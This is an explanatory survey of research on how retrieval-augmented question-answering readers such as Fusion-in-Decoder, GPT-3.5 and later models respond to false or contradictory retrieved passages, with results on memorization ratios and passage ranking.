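# How Fusion-in-Decoder, GPT-3.5 and later models read false or conflicting passages

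## How a question-answering system reads retrieved passages

Open-domain question answering is the task of answering factual questions from a large collection of documents, such as Wikipedia, without being told which document holds the answer. Most systems do this in two stages. A retriever searches the collection for the passages most similar to the question, and a reader, which is a language model, produces the answer from the question and those passages. This lets a fairly small model answer questions about facts it never memorised, and its operators can update its answers by changing the documents instead of retraining the model. But it also makes the answers depend on the accuracy of the documents. Between 2021 and 2024, several research groups gave false passages to readers, chiefly Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD), a model from Facebook AI Research, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. These readers often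 repeated the false answer, even when they also received a correct passage. Newer models have since replaced both, but the two-stage design is still in use.

### From the question to the passages

Someone once typed into Google, "When was the last time the Bills won their division?" The Buffalo Bills are an American football team in the AFC East division, and the recorded answer is 1995. In *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020) split the English Wikipedia of 20 December 2018 into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words, each preceded by the title of its article. Many later experiments used this kind of collection.

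The traditional way to search such a collection is BM25, a formula that matches the words of the question against the words of each passage and gives rare words more weight. It does badly when the wording differs. Karpukhin and colleagues give the example of someone asking for the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings*, where the useful passage has "villain". Their own retriever, DPR, compares meanings instead. One neural network, E_Q, turns the question into a list of 768 numbers (a vector), another, E_P, does the same for each passage, and the similarity of the two is their dot product:

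sim(q, p) = E_Q(q) · E_P(p)

The passage vectors do not depend on the question, so the system computes them in advance. To search, it encodes the question and finds the passages whose vectors have the highest dot products with the question's vector. On Natural Questions, a set of Google queries, DPR's top 20 passages included one with the answer for 78.4% of the test questions, compared with 59.1% for BM25.

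Karpukhin and colleagues trained the two networks on questions paired with a passage that contains the answer, pushing that passage's score above the scores of passages that answer other questions or none. A high score therefore means that a passage resembles those that answer similar questions, not that it is true. If someone changes "1995" to "1936" in a passage and leaves the other ninety or so words alone, there is little reason to expect its score to fall far.

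For the Bills question, one retrieved passage comes from the article on the team's 1995 season and mentions that they won the AFC East. The system passes it to the reader along with the other passages.

### Extractive and generative readers

An extractive reader can only mark a span of text in a passage. Karpukhin and colleagues used one that reads the question together with one passage at a time. *A Replication Study of Dense Passage Retriever* (2021) describes how the model predicts the tokens (words or pieces of words) where the answer starts and ends, and separately scores how relevant the passage is. The final answer is the best span in the highest-scoring passage. In the Bills example, that would be "1995" if the season article scores highest.

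If another passage gave 1936, the model would choose between the two dates only by comparing scores it had computed separately. Eight more passages with the correct date would not help, because this reader does not count agreement between passages. *Generation-Augmented Retrieval for Open-domain Question Answering* (2020) criticises many extractive systems for this and adds a vote that combines the scores of identical spans from different passages.

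A generative reader writes its answer token by token, so it can produce words that appear in no passage. It can draw on both the passages and its parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training and can state without a passage. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) tested their generative model on Natural Questions items for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. It still got 11.8% of them right, while an extractive reader, which can only copy from the passages, would get none. The drawback is that the answer alone does not show which source it came from.

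The model of Lewis and colleagues, RAG, computes the probability of an answer y from each passage z separately and averages the results, weighting each passage by its retrieval probability:

P(y | q) ≈ Σ P(z | q) · P(y | q, z), summed over the retrieved passages z

The original RAG model combines conflicting passages by adding up the answer probabilities it computes from each one, weighted by how well the passage matches the question. A false passage therefore counts for more the better it matches. The name "RAG" has since spread to the whole approach of retrieving text and then generating from it, and *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025) uses it in this sense.

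### Fusion-in-Decoder

In *Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering*, Izacard and Grave (2020) built a generative reader that could use a hundred passages at once. They started from T5, a pretrained language model with an encoder, which turns input text into vectors, and a decoder, which writes output text using those vectors.

The system takes a question q and N retrieved passages, p₁ to p_N, with N = 100 in the main experiments. For each passage separately, it joins q to the passage's title and text, cuts the result off at 250 tokens and runs it through the encoder, which returns one vector per token. The encoder's self-attention mixes information between every pair of tokens in the same run, so the vector for a token such as "1995" reflects the question and all the surrounding words, but nothing from the other passages.

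Next the system lays all the vectors end to end:

H = [Enc(q, p₁); Enc(q, p₂); … ; Enc(q, p_N)]

With a hundred passages, H holds up to 25,000 vectors. The decoder attends over H, which means that for each token of the answer it computes a weight for every vector in H and takes the weighted sum. Since the weights add up to one, more weight on one passage leaves less for the others. From this sum and the tokens already written, the decoder derives a probability for every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product over its tokens:

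P(y | q, p₁, …, p_N) = ∏ₜ P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, H)

Izacard and Grave have the decoder take the most probable token at each step, so it can settle a conflict between passages early in the answer. *Why So Gullible?* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2023) uses the example question of who created Victoria's Secret. The true passage names Roy Raymond and an altered one names Patrick Denham. Once the decoder has written "Roy", it has largely chosen between them, and "Raymond" follows.

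FiD encodes passages separately to reduce computation. Self-attention works on pairs of tokens, so a single run over 25,000 tokens would involve 625 million pairs, while a hundred runs over 250 tokens each involve 6.25 million. FiD can therefore read more passages, which improved its accuracy. Going from 10 passages to 100 raised its score by 3.5 points on Natural Questions and by 6 on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, whereas most extractive readers stopped improving at 10 to 20 passages. The larger version of FiD, with 770 million parameters, reached 51.4% on Natural Questions, compared with 41.5% for DPR's extractive reader and 44.5% for RAG.

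But because Fusion-in-Decoder encodes each passage separately, Enc(q, p₁) is the same set of vectors whether the other ninety-nine passages agree with p₁ or contradict it, so nothing in H can mark a date as disputed. Only the decoder can compare passages, and it has to do so through attention in the few steps it takes to write a short answer. This is possible in principle, since the decoder has many layers, but no part of the architecture is designed for it. The input also gives the decoder little help in choosing between contradictory passages, because it includes each article's title but no date, author or retrieval score.

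Wang, Yu and Zhang (2023), in *RFiD*, show that FiD can answer wrongly even when no retrieved passage is false. Asked when Disney's Art of Animation Resort opened, FiD answered 16 March 2002, the opening date of Art of Disney Animation, an attraction near Paris. Many of the hundred retrieved passages were about the attraction and only one was about the resort, which opened on 31 May 2012. Wang and colleagues attribute the error to the lack of any explicit mechanism for telling passages apart. One case cannot establish that, but their modified FiD, which first classifies each passage as containing an answer or not, answered this question correctly and scored up to 1.5 points higher on Natural Questions.

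Izacard and Grave fine-tuned a separate copy of FiD on each dataset, for 10,000 steps of 64 questions each. They trained each copy to give the accepted answer from ordinary Wikipedia passages. This training alone may make the model rely on retrieved passages.

### GPT-3.5 as a reader

In these experiments, GPT-3.5 is text-davinci-003, a general-purpose model that developers could use only through OpenAI's programming interface. The experimenters did not fine-tune it for the task. They put the passages, instruction and question into one prompt, and the model continued the text with an answer. Pan, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models*, tried it because specialised reader models had not been trained on conflicting information, and a model with broader training might cope better.

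Hong and colleagues' prompt begins with the retrieved passages for a worked example. An instruction to answer from both the passages and the model's own knowledge comes next, without giving either source priority. The prompt then gives the example's question (who developed the first periodic table with eight columns) and its answer (Dmitri Mendeleev), followed by the passages and question for the real test. Because answers vary with the choice of example, Hong and colleagues ran each test question with five different examples, took the ten most probable answers from each run, and kept the answer with the highest combined probability.

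GPT-3.5 accepted only 4,097 tokens in total, and the worked example included its own passages, so Hong and colleagues used five passages per question. They gave FiD the same five for a fair comparison. Pan and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 ten passages and FiD a hundred. Their results for the two models therefore reflect a difference in the amount of evidence as well as in the model, so the gap can't be attributed to susceptibility to false passages alone.

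A GPT-type model processes its prompt as one continuous text, in which each token can attend to all the tokens before it, so the vectors for the fourth passage can already reflect the first three. GPT-3.5 can therefore combine information from contradictory passages while it is still processing the input, earlier than FiD does. Only experiments can show whether this helped.

People outside OpenAI can no longer repeat those experiments on the same model. OpenAI announced on 6 July 2023, in *GPT-4 API general availability*, that text-davinci-003 would shut down on 4 January 2024, and the company's list of retired models, *Deprecations*, gives the same date. The replacement it recommended, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, had a shutdown date of 28 September 2026.

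### The datasets and exact match

Three sets of questions recur in this research. The sizes are those that Karpukhin and colleagues give.

| Dataset | Where the questions come from | Training | Development | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Google searches; annotators marked the answers in Wikipedia | 79,168 | 8,757 | 3,610 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia and quiz-league websites | 78,785 | 8,837 | 11,313 |
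| SQuAD | Annotators wrote questions about a Wikipedia paragraph in front of them | 78,713 | 8,886 | 10,570 |

The open-domain version of Natural Questions drops every answer longer than five tokens, which leaves mostly names, dates, numbers and places. SQuAD suits open-domain work less well because many of its questions are hard to understand without the paragraph that prompted them. They also share so many words with that paragraph that BM25 has an unusual advantage.

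The usual score is exact match (EM), the percentage of questions for which the reader's answer equals an accepted answer word for word. Before comparing them, the scoring program puts both in lower case and removes articles, punctuation and extra spaces. A correct answer can still fail because of its format. For example, Pan and colleagues include a question about the minimum COVID-19 vaccine effectiveness that would have satisfied Anthony Fauci in June 2020. The accepted answers are "70 percent", "70 to 75" and "70 to 75 percent", so a reader that wrote "70%" would fail, because removing the sign leaves "70". FiD learned the expected format in fine-tuning, while GPT-3.5 had at most a worked example to imitate, so exact match probably lowers GPT-3.5's score more.

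EM also treats all errors the same. If the score drops after a false passage is added, the reader may have given the passage's false answer or something else. Experimenters have to count the answers that match the false passage separately to tell the two apart.

### Conflicts between sources, and what "relevant" leaves open

Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, study conflicts between the passages and the reader's parametric knowledge, which is what the model learned in training, and conflicts among the passages themselves. Suppose a reader learned in training that the Bills last won their division in 1995. If an experimenter changes the year to 1936 in every passage that mentions it, the passages agree with one another and contradict only what the reader learned. If the experimenter changes only half of them, the passages also contradict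 each other, and the correct answer is available both in the reader's parametric knowledge and in the unchanged passages. A reader that learned nothing about the Bills in training has false information in the first case but no conflict.

Outside experiments, passages conflict for many reasons. Editors update one page and leave another out of date, someone plants a falsehood, or writers hold different opinions. Passages may also disagree because the question is ambiguous, even if none is false. Researchers therefore differ on what a good reader should do. Chen and colleagues want it not to give a single answer when the evidence conflicts. Hong and colleagues want it to identify the wrong passage and still give the correct answer, which assumes that a correct answer exists and that the reader has some way to find it.

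*Phrase Retrieval Learns Passage Retrieval, Too* (2021) records the convention that a passage is relevant to a question if it contains the answer. In practice, a program checks this by searching the text for the answer string. This convention fails to distinguish whether a passage is about what the question asks, whether it states an answer, and whether that answer is true. The passages about the Paris attraction state a correct date but are not about the resort. Chen and colleagues altered the Bills passage so that the 1995 team "did not win" the AFC East. The altered passage is on the right subject and contains the string "1995", but it no longer offers 1995 as an answer. The version with 1936 is on the right subject and is answer-bearing, meaning that it states an answer to the question, but the answer is false. Wang and colleagues, who label passages by the same string test, acknowledge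 that an answer as common as "2" will appear in passages unrelated to the question.

DPR is trained to retrieve relevant passages and, through the choice of training examples, to favor those that contain an answer. FiD is trained to find that answer and write it out. Neither is trained to judge whether a passage is true. A reader model could in principle assess truth indirectly, by checking a passage against what it learned in training, by seeing how many other passages agree, or by considering the passage's source, but FiD's input leaves out nearly all the information needed to judge the source.

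Even the experimenters' labels can be unreliable. Hong and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite the Bills passage so that it would no longer support the accepted answer. The new text says the team finished 13–3 in 2020 and won the division for the first time since 1995. Their dataset labels this passage counterfactual, and a reader that answered "2020" would score nothing, but the Bills did win the AFC East that year. The accepted answer comes from a copy of Wikipedia made two years earlier.

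## When every passage contradicts the reader's memory

The simplest conflict to create is between a passage and the reader's parametric knowledge. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) created such conflicts on a large scale in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, and later researchers borrowed their method and measure. Longpre's team wanted readers to follow the passage, because updating the documents achieves little if the reader keeps giving an outdated answer. They therefore counted the original answer as an error, even though the passages in their tests were false. Someone worried about false documents would count the original answer as a success.

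### Entity substitution

Longpre and colleagues asked the reader who the United States fought in World War I. The original passage mentions that the country declared war on Germany on 6 April 1917. They changed only "Germany" to "Taiwan", and the reader still answered "Germany".

An example consists of a question q, an answer a and a passage c. Substitution turns (q, a, c) into (q, a′, c′), where a′ is the substitute answer and c′ is the passage with every occurrence of a replaced by a′. A program uses spaCy, a language-processing library, to check that the answer is a person, date, number, organisation or location, and to find its entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts. It discards questions with any other kind of answer. For the rest, it picks a substitute answer according to one of four rules. The examples below are for the question "Who do you meet at the gates of heaven?"

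| Substitution | Replacement | Example | Fluent | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (original passage) | Saint Peter | 98% | 91% |
| Corpus | A random answer of the same type from the same dataset | Mary Quant | 84% | 82% |
| Popularity | A Wikidata entity of the same type, with a chosen number of Wikipedia page views | John Wayne | 98% | 87% |
| Alias | Another name for the same entity | Simon Peter | 86% | 80% |
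| Type swap | An answer of a different type | the United Nations | 16% | not graded |

The last two columns come from a check the researchers ran themselves on 80 to 100 Natural Questions examples of each kind. A passage counted as fluent if the replacement fitted grammatically. For correctness, the grader saw only the question and the altered passage, and marked the words that answered the question. Graders also missed the expected answer in 9% of the unaltered passages, so corpus substitution, the kind used in the main experiments, lowered correctness by about nine points relative to those. Neither check measures whether a passage is believable, so one in which Mary Quant, a fashion designer, guards the gates of heaven can pass both.

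### The memorization ratio

Longpre and colleagues kept only the questions that a reader had answered correctly from the unaltered passage. They then sorted its answers to the altered passage into original, substitute and other. If p_o is the share of original answers and p_s the share of substitute answers, the memorization ratio is

M_R = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

For Natural Questions, Chen and colleagues report 17% original answers and 47% substitute answers, which gives a ratio of 17 / (17 + 47), or about 27%. The ratio leaves out the remaining 36% of answers, which were neither, so it does not mean that the reader gave the original answer to 27% of the questions. A reader that answered mostly nonsense could still have a ratio of zero.

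In a sample of 40 discarded answers from the corpus substitutions, nearly half were words that the passage did not contain. For example, when the passage was altered to say that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile", the reader answered "the oiled bird". (It means "the crazy chicken".) Other discarded answers were versions of the original or substitute answer that exact match failed to recognise, such as "the astros" for "the Houston Astros".

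### A T5 reader with one passage

The main reader was T5, on which FiD is also built. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned it on Natural Questions, giving it only DPR's top passage for each question. For testing, they skipped the retriever and gave the model a passage known to contain the answer, either intact or altered. They trained another copy on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles.

After corpus substitution, the Natural Questions reader gave the original answer up to 20% of the time and the substitute rarely more than half the time. The NewsQA reader gave the original answer up to 75% of the time. The results depended heavily on whether the answer had appeared in training. For the Natural Questions reader, the memorization ratio was 29.5% on training questions, 27.1% on development questions whose answers also occur in the training set, and 1.5% on development questions with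 new answers. In this reader, what Longpre and colleagues call over-reliance on memory was mostly a tendency to repeat answers from the training set.

Larger readers answered from memory more often. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned T5 in four sizes, from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. As size increased, the memorization ratio on questions with familiar answers rose from under 15% to at least 50%, with no sign of levelling off. At the largest sizes, it also rose on questions with new answers.

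The quality of the retrieved passages in training also had a strong effect. Longpre and colleagues trained more readers on passages that the retriever had ranked lower instead of the top passage, and did the same with TF-IDF, an older word-matching method. The less often the training passages contained the answer, the higher the memorization ratio. When a passage lacks the answer, the model can reduce its error only by producing the answer from its parameters, and many such examples teach it to do that. Training on passages that always contained the answer brought the ratio close to its minimum, but having someone identify those passages is expensive.

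An extractive reader can't give an answer that is no longer in the passage, so its ratio should be close to zero. Longpre and colleagues confirmed this with RoBERTa, a pretrained language model that they trained to mark answer spans. But on questions it had answered correctly before the edit, RoBERTa marked an answer that was neither the original nor the substitute at least 15% of the time, and 27% of the time on NewsQA. Alias substitution had a similar effect on T5. An alias such as "Simon Peter" doesn't contradict the original answer, yet T5 gave neither name in at least 15% of such cases. Some of the errors must therefore come from the edit itself and not from a conflict with memory.

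The type swaps are this study's closest test of whether a reader detects an absurd passage. When a name or place replaced a date or number, T5 still gave the original answer at least 83% of the time on questions with familiar answers. It adopted replacements for names much more often, and for people's names it did so more often when the substitute was famous. Longpre and colleagues suggest that such readers may be partly protected, by accident, against planted documents with obviously false answers. This protection largely disappeared on questions with new answers.

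They also checked whether the model's probabilities revealed the conflict. On questions with familiar answers, T5 was less confident after the substitution in about 74% of cases. A system could use this drop in confidence to withhold doubtful answers, though they point out that it would then give no answer instead of a wrong one.

### Training on substituted passages

Longpre and colleagues addressed this by adding altered passages to the training set. Wherever DPR's passage contained the answer to a training question, they added a second copy of the example with a corpus substitution in the passage and made the substitute the correct answer. This enlarged the training set by a quarter. Each of these questions now appeared with two different answers, and only the passage determined which was correct.

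| Questions | Memorization ratio, before and after | Exact match on unaltered passages, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, training | 29.5% → 2.6% | 70.9% → 64.9% |
| Natural Questions, familiar answers | 27.1% → 1.9% | 62.7% → 64.2% |
| Natural Questions, new answers | 1.5% → 0.0% | 32.9% → 40.0% |
| NewsQA | 9.3% → 0.6% | 21.4% → 25.8% |

The gain on unfamiliar data was thus 4 to 7 points. In their introduction, Longpre and colleagues describe it as a gain in F1, which gives credit for partly matching answers, but in their results they describe it as a gain in exact match. Accuracy on the training questions fell, as one would expect if the reader had stopped repeating memorized answers.

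In the row for new answers, the memorization ratio was already only 1.5% before the extra training, so the reader rarely gave the original answer. Surprisingly, its accuracy on ordinary passages still rose by 7 points after the training. The ratio counts only memories of the correct answer, and before the training the reader may often have ignored a good passage in favour of some other answer it had learned.

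The remedy rewards a reader for repeating whatever the passage states, true or false. Researchers still build on it. *Faithfulness-QA* (Ju, Wang and Zhang, 2026) applies entity substitution to SQuAD and TriviaQA to produce 99,094 examples for training models to follow retrieved text. Its program, like the original one, replaces a name wherever it occurs. In a passage about the actor David Soul, it changed "Chicago" to "Amritsar", which moved his birthplace to "Amritsar, Illinois" and renamed the baseball team the Amritsar White Sox. Ju and colleagues acknowledge that such passages are implausible, but their automatic checks do not test for implausibility.

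### The same test with a hundred passages

Chen and colleagues considered a single passage unrealistic, since the best systems of the time read many. They repeated the test with FiD, training versions on 1, 5, 20 and 50 passages per question and using its developers' released version for 100. In every retrieved passage that mentioned the answer, they replaced it with a random answer of the same type. As before, they kept only questions whose answer was a named entity and that the reader had got right, which removed 70 to 80% of Natural Questions and about 60% of TriviaQA. Each version of FiD got different questions right, so the rows below cover somewhat different sets.

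| Passages per question | Passages include the answer (NQ) | Original answer (NQ) | Substitute answer (NQ) | Memorization ratio (NQ) | Memorization ratio (TriviaQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.5% | 10.1% | 61.1% | 14.1% | 34.8% |
| 5 | 72.9% | 2.7% | 53.1% | 4.8% | 16.9% |
| 20 | 83.1% | 1.0% | 50.0% | 2.0% | 14.5% |
| 50 | 86.8% | 1.1% | 50.4% | 2.1% | 10.6% |
| 100 | 88.7% | 2.4% | 64.5% | 3.6% | 8.5% |

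On Natural Questions (NQ in the table), most of the fall came between one passage and five. The slight rise at 100 may have nothing to do with the number of passages, because other people had trained that version. With 100 altered passages, FiD repeated the false answer for nearly two-thirds of the questions it had previously got right, gave the correct answer for 2.4%, and gave some other answer for the remaining third. The 2.4% rate would suit an operator who wants the system to follow updated documents, but it also means that FiD almost never answered correctly from memory when every document was wrong in the same way.

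Chen and colleagues found the same dependence on the passages without altering the passages. FiD's answer consisted of words that appeared in none of its 100 passages for 3.4% of Natural Questions and 6.2% of TriviaQA questions. The rate for the original RAG model, with five passages, was 20.2% on Natural Questions.

In 11% of Natural Questions, none of the passages contained the correct answer. FiD still copied its answer from them 82.9% of the time, and those answers were all necessarily wrong. When it generated an answer that was not in the passages, it was right 21.3% of the time.

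An answer that appears in a passage could still have come from FiD's memory, so Chen and colleagues also trained a T5 model to answer the same questions without passages. FiD's answer differed from this model's for 70.9% of Natural Questions, which is strong evidence that FiD drew its answers mostly from the passages.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Longpre and colleagues report a reader that ignores its passage too often, while Chen and colleagues report one that almost never does. The obvious difference is the number of passages, which seems to matter mainly because it affects training. The answer was missing from the retrieved text in more than half of the Natural Questions training examples with one passage per question, but in only about one in nine with a hundred passages. When the answer was missing, the model had to learn to supply it from its parameters.

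Chen and colleagues separated the effect of training from that of testing by giving a single passage to the version of FiD trained on 100. If the number of passages at test time were responsible for its low memorization ratio, the ratio should have risen sharply. On Natural Questions it was 1.5%, lower than with all 100 passages. On TriviaQA it rose from 8.5% to 13.3%, so the additional passages had some effect there, but it was far below the 34.8% of the version trained on one passage.

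Longpre and colleagues' experiment with lower-ranked passages fits this explanation. They kept the number of passages at one and changed only how often it contained the answer, and the ratio moved in the same direction. The two studies agree about what makes a reader fall back on memory, though their training led readers to do so to different degrees.

This does not explain everything. With one passage each, Longpre and colleagues' reader had a ratio of 27% and Chen and colleagues' had 14.1%. The two groups used different versions of Natural Questions. The 27% also matches Longpre and colleagues' figure for questions with familiar answers, whereas Chen and colleagues included questions with new ones. But about 86% of the questions in Chen and colleagues' main test had familiar answers too, so this can explain only part of the gap. The reader's design also seems to matter. RAG had a ratio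 of 15.3% with five passages, even though its training passages contained the answer more often than the one-passage FiD's did. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because RAG averages over separate passages.

Chen and colleagues also asked whether the answers FiD still gave from memory came from T5's original pretraining or from fine-tuning on the questions. With all passages altered, FiD's ratio on Natural Questions was 4.1% when the answer had occurred in the fine-tuning set and 0.5% when it had not. On TriviaQA the figures were 9.4% and 2.8%. They conclude that nearly all of these answers came from fine-tuning. Longpre and colleagues found a similar contrast. However, answers that recur in a dataset may also be ones that T5 saw often in pretraining.

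The ratio was also low on datasets FiD had not trained on. When FiD was trained on Natural Questions and tested on TriviaQA, the ratio was 22.9% with one passage and 8.6% with 100. However, Chen and colleagues warn that their findings would not hold for models with much more parametric knowledge, or where retrieval is much worse.

### Implausible passages and later models

In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4, which had much more parametric knowledge than earlier models, and questioned the method of entity substitution. In one example, "London" replaces "Washington D.C." in a sentence about the capital of the USA and its Washington Monument. ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C.", but the rest of the sentence also pointed to that answer.

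Xie and colleagues instead had ChatGPT write whole passages supporting a false answer. One describes Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France and the home of the royal palace. They took questions from PopQA, a set generated from Wikidata, and kept those for which the model being tested had given a stable answer from memory, whether right or wrong. The model then had to choose between that answer, the contradictory one and "uncertain". The memorization ratio is the share of responses that kept the remembered answer, leaving out "uncertain" ones. With two passages for the contradictory answer and none for the remembered one, it was 3.7% for ChatGPT and 8.9% for GPT-4.

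With entity substitution, however, the same models mostly answered from memory, and larger models did so more than smaller ones from the same family. Xie and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at noticing incoherent text. If so, Longpre and colleagues' result on model size may partly reflect how crude the edits were.

FiD does not seem to have been sensitive to whether the altered passages were coherent. Some of Chen and colleagues' random substitutes were absurd. One altered set of passages had the Detroit Lions playing "Heartbreak Hotel" on Thanksgiving. When they used more sensible substitutes, taken from other valid readings of the same questions, FiD gave the original answer slightly more often, 5.8% of the time instead of 2.4%. They traced the increase to questions whose answers had appeared in training. This is a weaker test of coherence than rewriting the passage, because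 replacing one name with a better one leaves the rest of the passage unchanged.

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, returned to both questions with 31 open models, from GPT-2 to the recent Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families. They gave each model a false sentence, such as one naming London as the capital of Poland, and then asked for the fact. Larger models still tended to give more memorised answers (rank correlation 0.53), but results varied widely between families, and rewording the question could shift a single model's result by as much as 95 percentage points. When Fouilhé and colleagues replaced the false sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens, the probability of the false answer rose in all 31 models, by a median of 19 points. This supports Xie and colleagues. Fouilhé and colleagues also found that some small models gave few memorised answers simply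 because they had not learned the facts. Even without a false sentence, these models could not say who wrote the books in the test.

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) went further in *MemoReason*, replacing the names, dates and numbers throughout 100 Wikipedia introductions with invented ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of their nine models, answered 95.7% of questions correctly from the real texts and 92.3% from the invented ones. Across the nine models, at most 3.2% of the wrong answers were the real answer recalled from memory. This test differs from the one with Taiwan because a text about an invented space programme contradicts little that a model has learned. When they replaced only some of the entities, accuracy was lowest with about half replaced and partly recovered as more were replaced.

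Recent commercial models follow a single false sentence almost every time, according to *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* by Jeripity Venkata (2026), an independent researcher. The study put one false sentence before each of 450 PopQA questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer in 99.1% of cases, GPT-5.5 in 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 97.6%. The prompt contained only the sentence and the question, so a model could reasonably treat the sentence as a premise. When the prompt kept the false sentence but added an instruction to answer from the model's own knowledge, the rate fell to between 6% and 71% across five models.

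## When retrieved passages contradict each other

When every passage gave the same false answer, FiD mostly repeated it. A search is more likely to return a mixture, which Chen and colleagues imitated by altering only some of the hundred passages, so that FiD received both the correct answer and a false one. They concluded that FiD follows a few highly ranked passages and uses its parametric knowledge to break ties. Their results support the claim about highly ranked passages much better than the claim about parametric knowledge.

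### Altering some of the passages

On average, 16.7 of the 100 passages retrieved for a Natural Questions item mention the answer, and 21.5 do so for TriviaQA. Chen and colleagues applied entity substitution to a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the passages that mention the answer. When they altered half, FiD read about eight passages with the original answer, eight with the substitute and more than eighty with neither for an average Natural Questions item. As before, they kept only questions that FiD had answered correctly from the unaltered passages.

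When they altered a random half, FiD gave the original answer to 52% of Natural Questions items and the substitute to 25%. On TriviaQA the figures were 59% and 15%. The remaining answers, about a quarter in each case, were neither. An appendix gives the full range for those Natural Questions items that also appear in AmbigQA, a dataset of questions with more than one valid reading:

| Share of answer-mentioning passages altered | Original answer | Substitute answer | Other answer |
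|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 74.9% | 6.4% | 18.7% |
| 50% | 51.8% | 24.7% | 23.5% |
| 75% | 27.9% | 43.0% | 29.1% |
| 100% | 2.4% | 65.3% | 32.3% |

Altering a random quarter of the passages changed about 8% of the answers, while altering the top-ranked quarter, roughly four passages, changed about 30%. (The 8% appears to count only answers that changed to the substitute, since the table shows a much larger drop in the share of original answers.) The effect was about the same whether they ranked passages by the retriever's score or by the attention FiD's decoder gave each passage while producing the first token of its answer.

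Chen and colleagues then reversed the test. They altered every passage except the one, three or five that received the most attention.

| Passages left unaltered | Original / substitute (Natural Questions) | Original / substitute (TriviaQA) |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 41.3% / 33.1% | 41.4% / 36.6% |
| Top 3 | 69.2% / 12.4% | 66.4% / 19.9% |
| Top 5 | 78.5% / 6.0% | 77.1% / 12.7% |

If every passage that mentions an answer counted equally, FiD would give the original answer about 6% of the time when it read one correct passage and some sixteen false ones. It gave that answer 41% of the time. The passages with the most attention are presumably the ones FiD had used to get the question right, which exaggerates the effect. But the retriever's top-ranked passages also had far more influence than average, and its ranking does not depend on FiD's answer. A dozen correct passages further down the list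 are therefore weak protection against a few false ones at the top.

### Whether memory breaks the tie

When equal numbers of passages supported the original answer and the substitute, FiD gave the original two to four times as often. Chen and colleagues attribute this to parametric knowledge, but their design could produce much of the difference without it. They kept only questions for which FiD gave the original answer when no passage was altered, and they chose the substitutes at random, so some were absurd. Even when they altered every passage, FiD gave the substitute only 64.5% of the time on Natural Questions and 52.6% on TriviaQA.

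By a rough calculation, these two facts explain more than half of FiD's apparent preference for the original answer, without any role for memory. The calculation assumes a reader with no memory that takes its answer from one randomly chosen passage among those that mention an answer. From an unaltered passage it always gives the original answer, and from an altered one it gives the substitute as often as FiD did when all the passages were altered. With half of the passages altered, this reader would give the original answer 50% of the time on both datasets, and the substitute 32% of the time on Natural Questions and 26% on TriviaQA. The gap between the two answers would be 18 points on Natural Questions, compared with 27 for FiD, and 24 points on TriviaQA, compared with 44 for FiD. In the first table, too, the share of original answers falls almost exactly in step with the share of unaltered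 passages.

Memory probably accounts for some of the rest. FiD's preference was stronger for answers that occur in the training set, as we would expect if it were recalling them from fine-tuning. With half the passages altered, the memorization ratio on Natural Questions was 70.9% for these answers and 61.8% for new ones. On TriviaQA the ratios were 81.4% and 75.3%. The imaginary reader without memory would have a ratio of 61% on Natural Questions, almost the same as FiD's for new answers. On TriviaQA it would have 66%, about ten points below FiD's for new answers, perhaps because T5 had learned some of those facts in pretraining.

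Chen and colleagues took their more sensible substitutes from AmbigQA and from SituatedQA, which records how the answers to questions change over time. In the main text, they report that FiD was less likely to give the original answer, but in Appendix B they report that it was more likely to. The appendix is right for the case where every passage was altered. When half the passages were altered, the share of original answers hardly changed, but the share of substitute answers rose by 3 points with AmbigQA and 9 with SituatedQA, mostly replacing answers that were neither. The SituatedQA result comes from only 55 questions.

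Using AmbigQA substitutes as the new answers lowered the memorization ratio from 61.8% to 55.1%, close to an even split. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a subtle use of parametric knowledge to pick the more reasonable candidate. That may be so, but ruling out "Heartbreak Hotel" because it is not a football team is different from recalling which team played.

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) left FiD out of their experiments in *Tug-of-War Between Knowledge* because they considered it too small to answer well from memory. The hypothesis is easier to test on larger models. Xie and colleagues also gave their models coherent passages supporting both the remembered answer and the contradictory one.

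| Passages for the remembered answer / against it | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 2 | 30.0% | 50.3% | 21.6% |
| 1 / 1 | 43.0% | 65.4% | 58.4% |
| 2 / 2 | 63.3% | 75.4% | 62.9% |
| 2 / 1 | 86.2% | 91.0% | 72.9% |

On PopQA, with one passage on each side, GPT-4 kept its remembered answer about two thirds of the time, and 80% of the time for the most popular subjects, as measured by memorization ratio. ChatGPT gave up its remembered answer more often than not, but with two passages on each side all three models favoured their remembered answers. The number of passages usually had a larger effect than memory. Jin and colleagues likewise found that the eight models they tested tended to follow the more frequent evidence and to prefer evidence that matched their memory, whether or not it was correct.

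A model can favor an answer it remembers even when the text offers no evidence for it. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (2024) tested prompts in which a document containing the correct answer was followed by the model's own wrong answer, labeled "Unrelated text". With this addition, models kept the wrong answer more often on every dataset.

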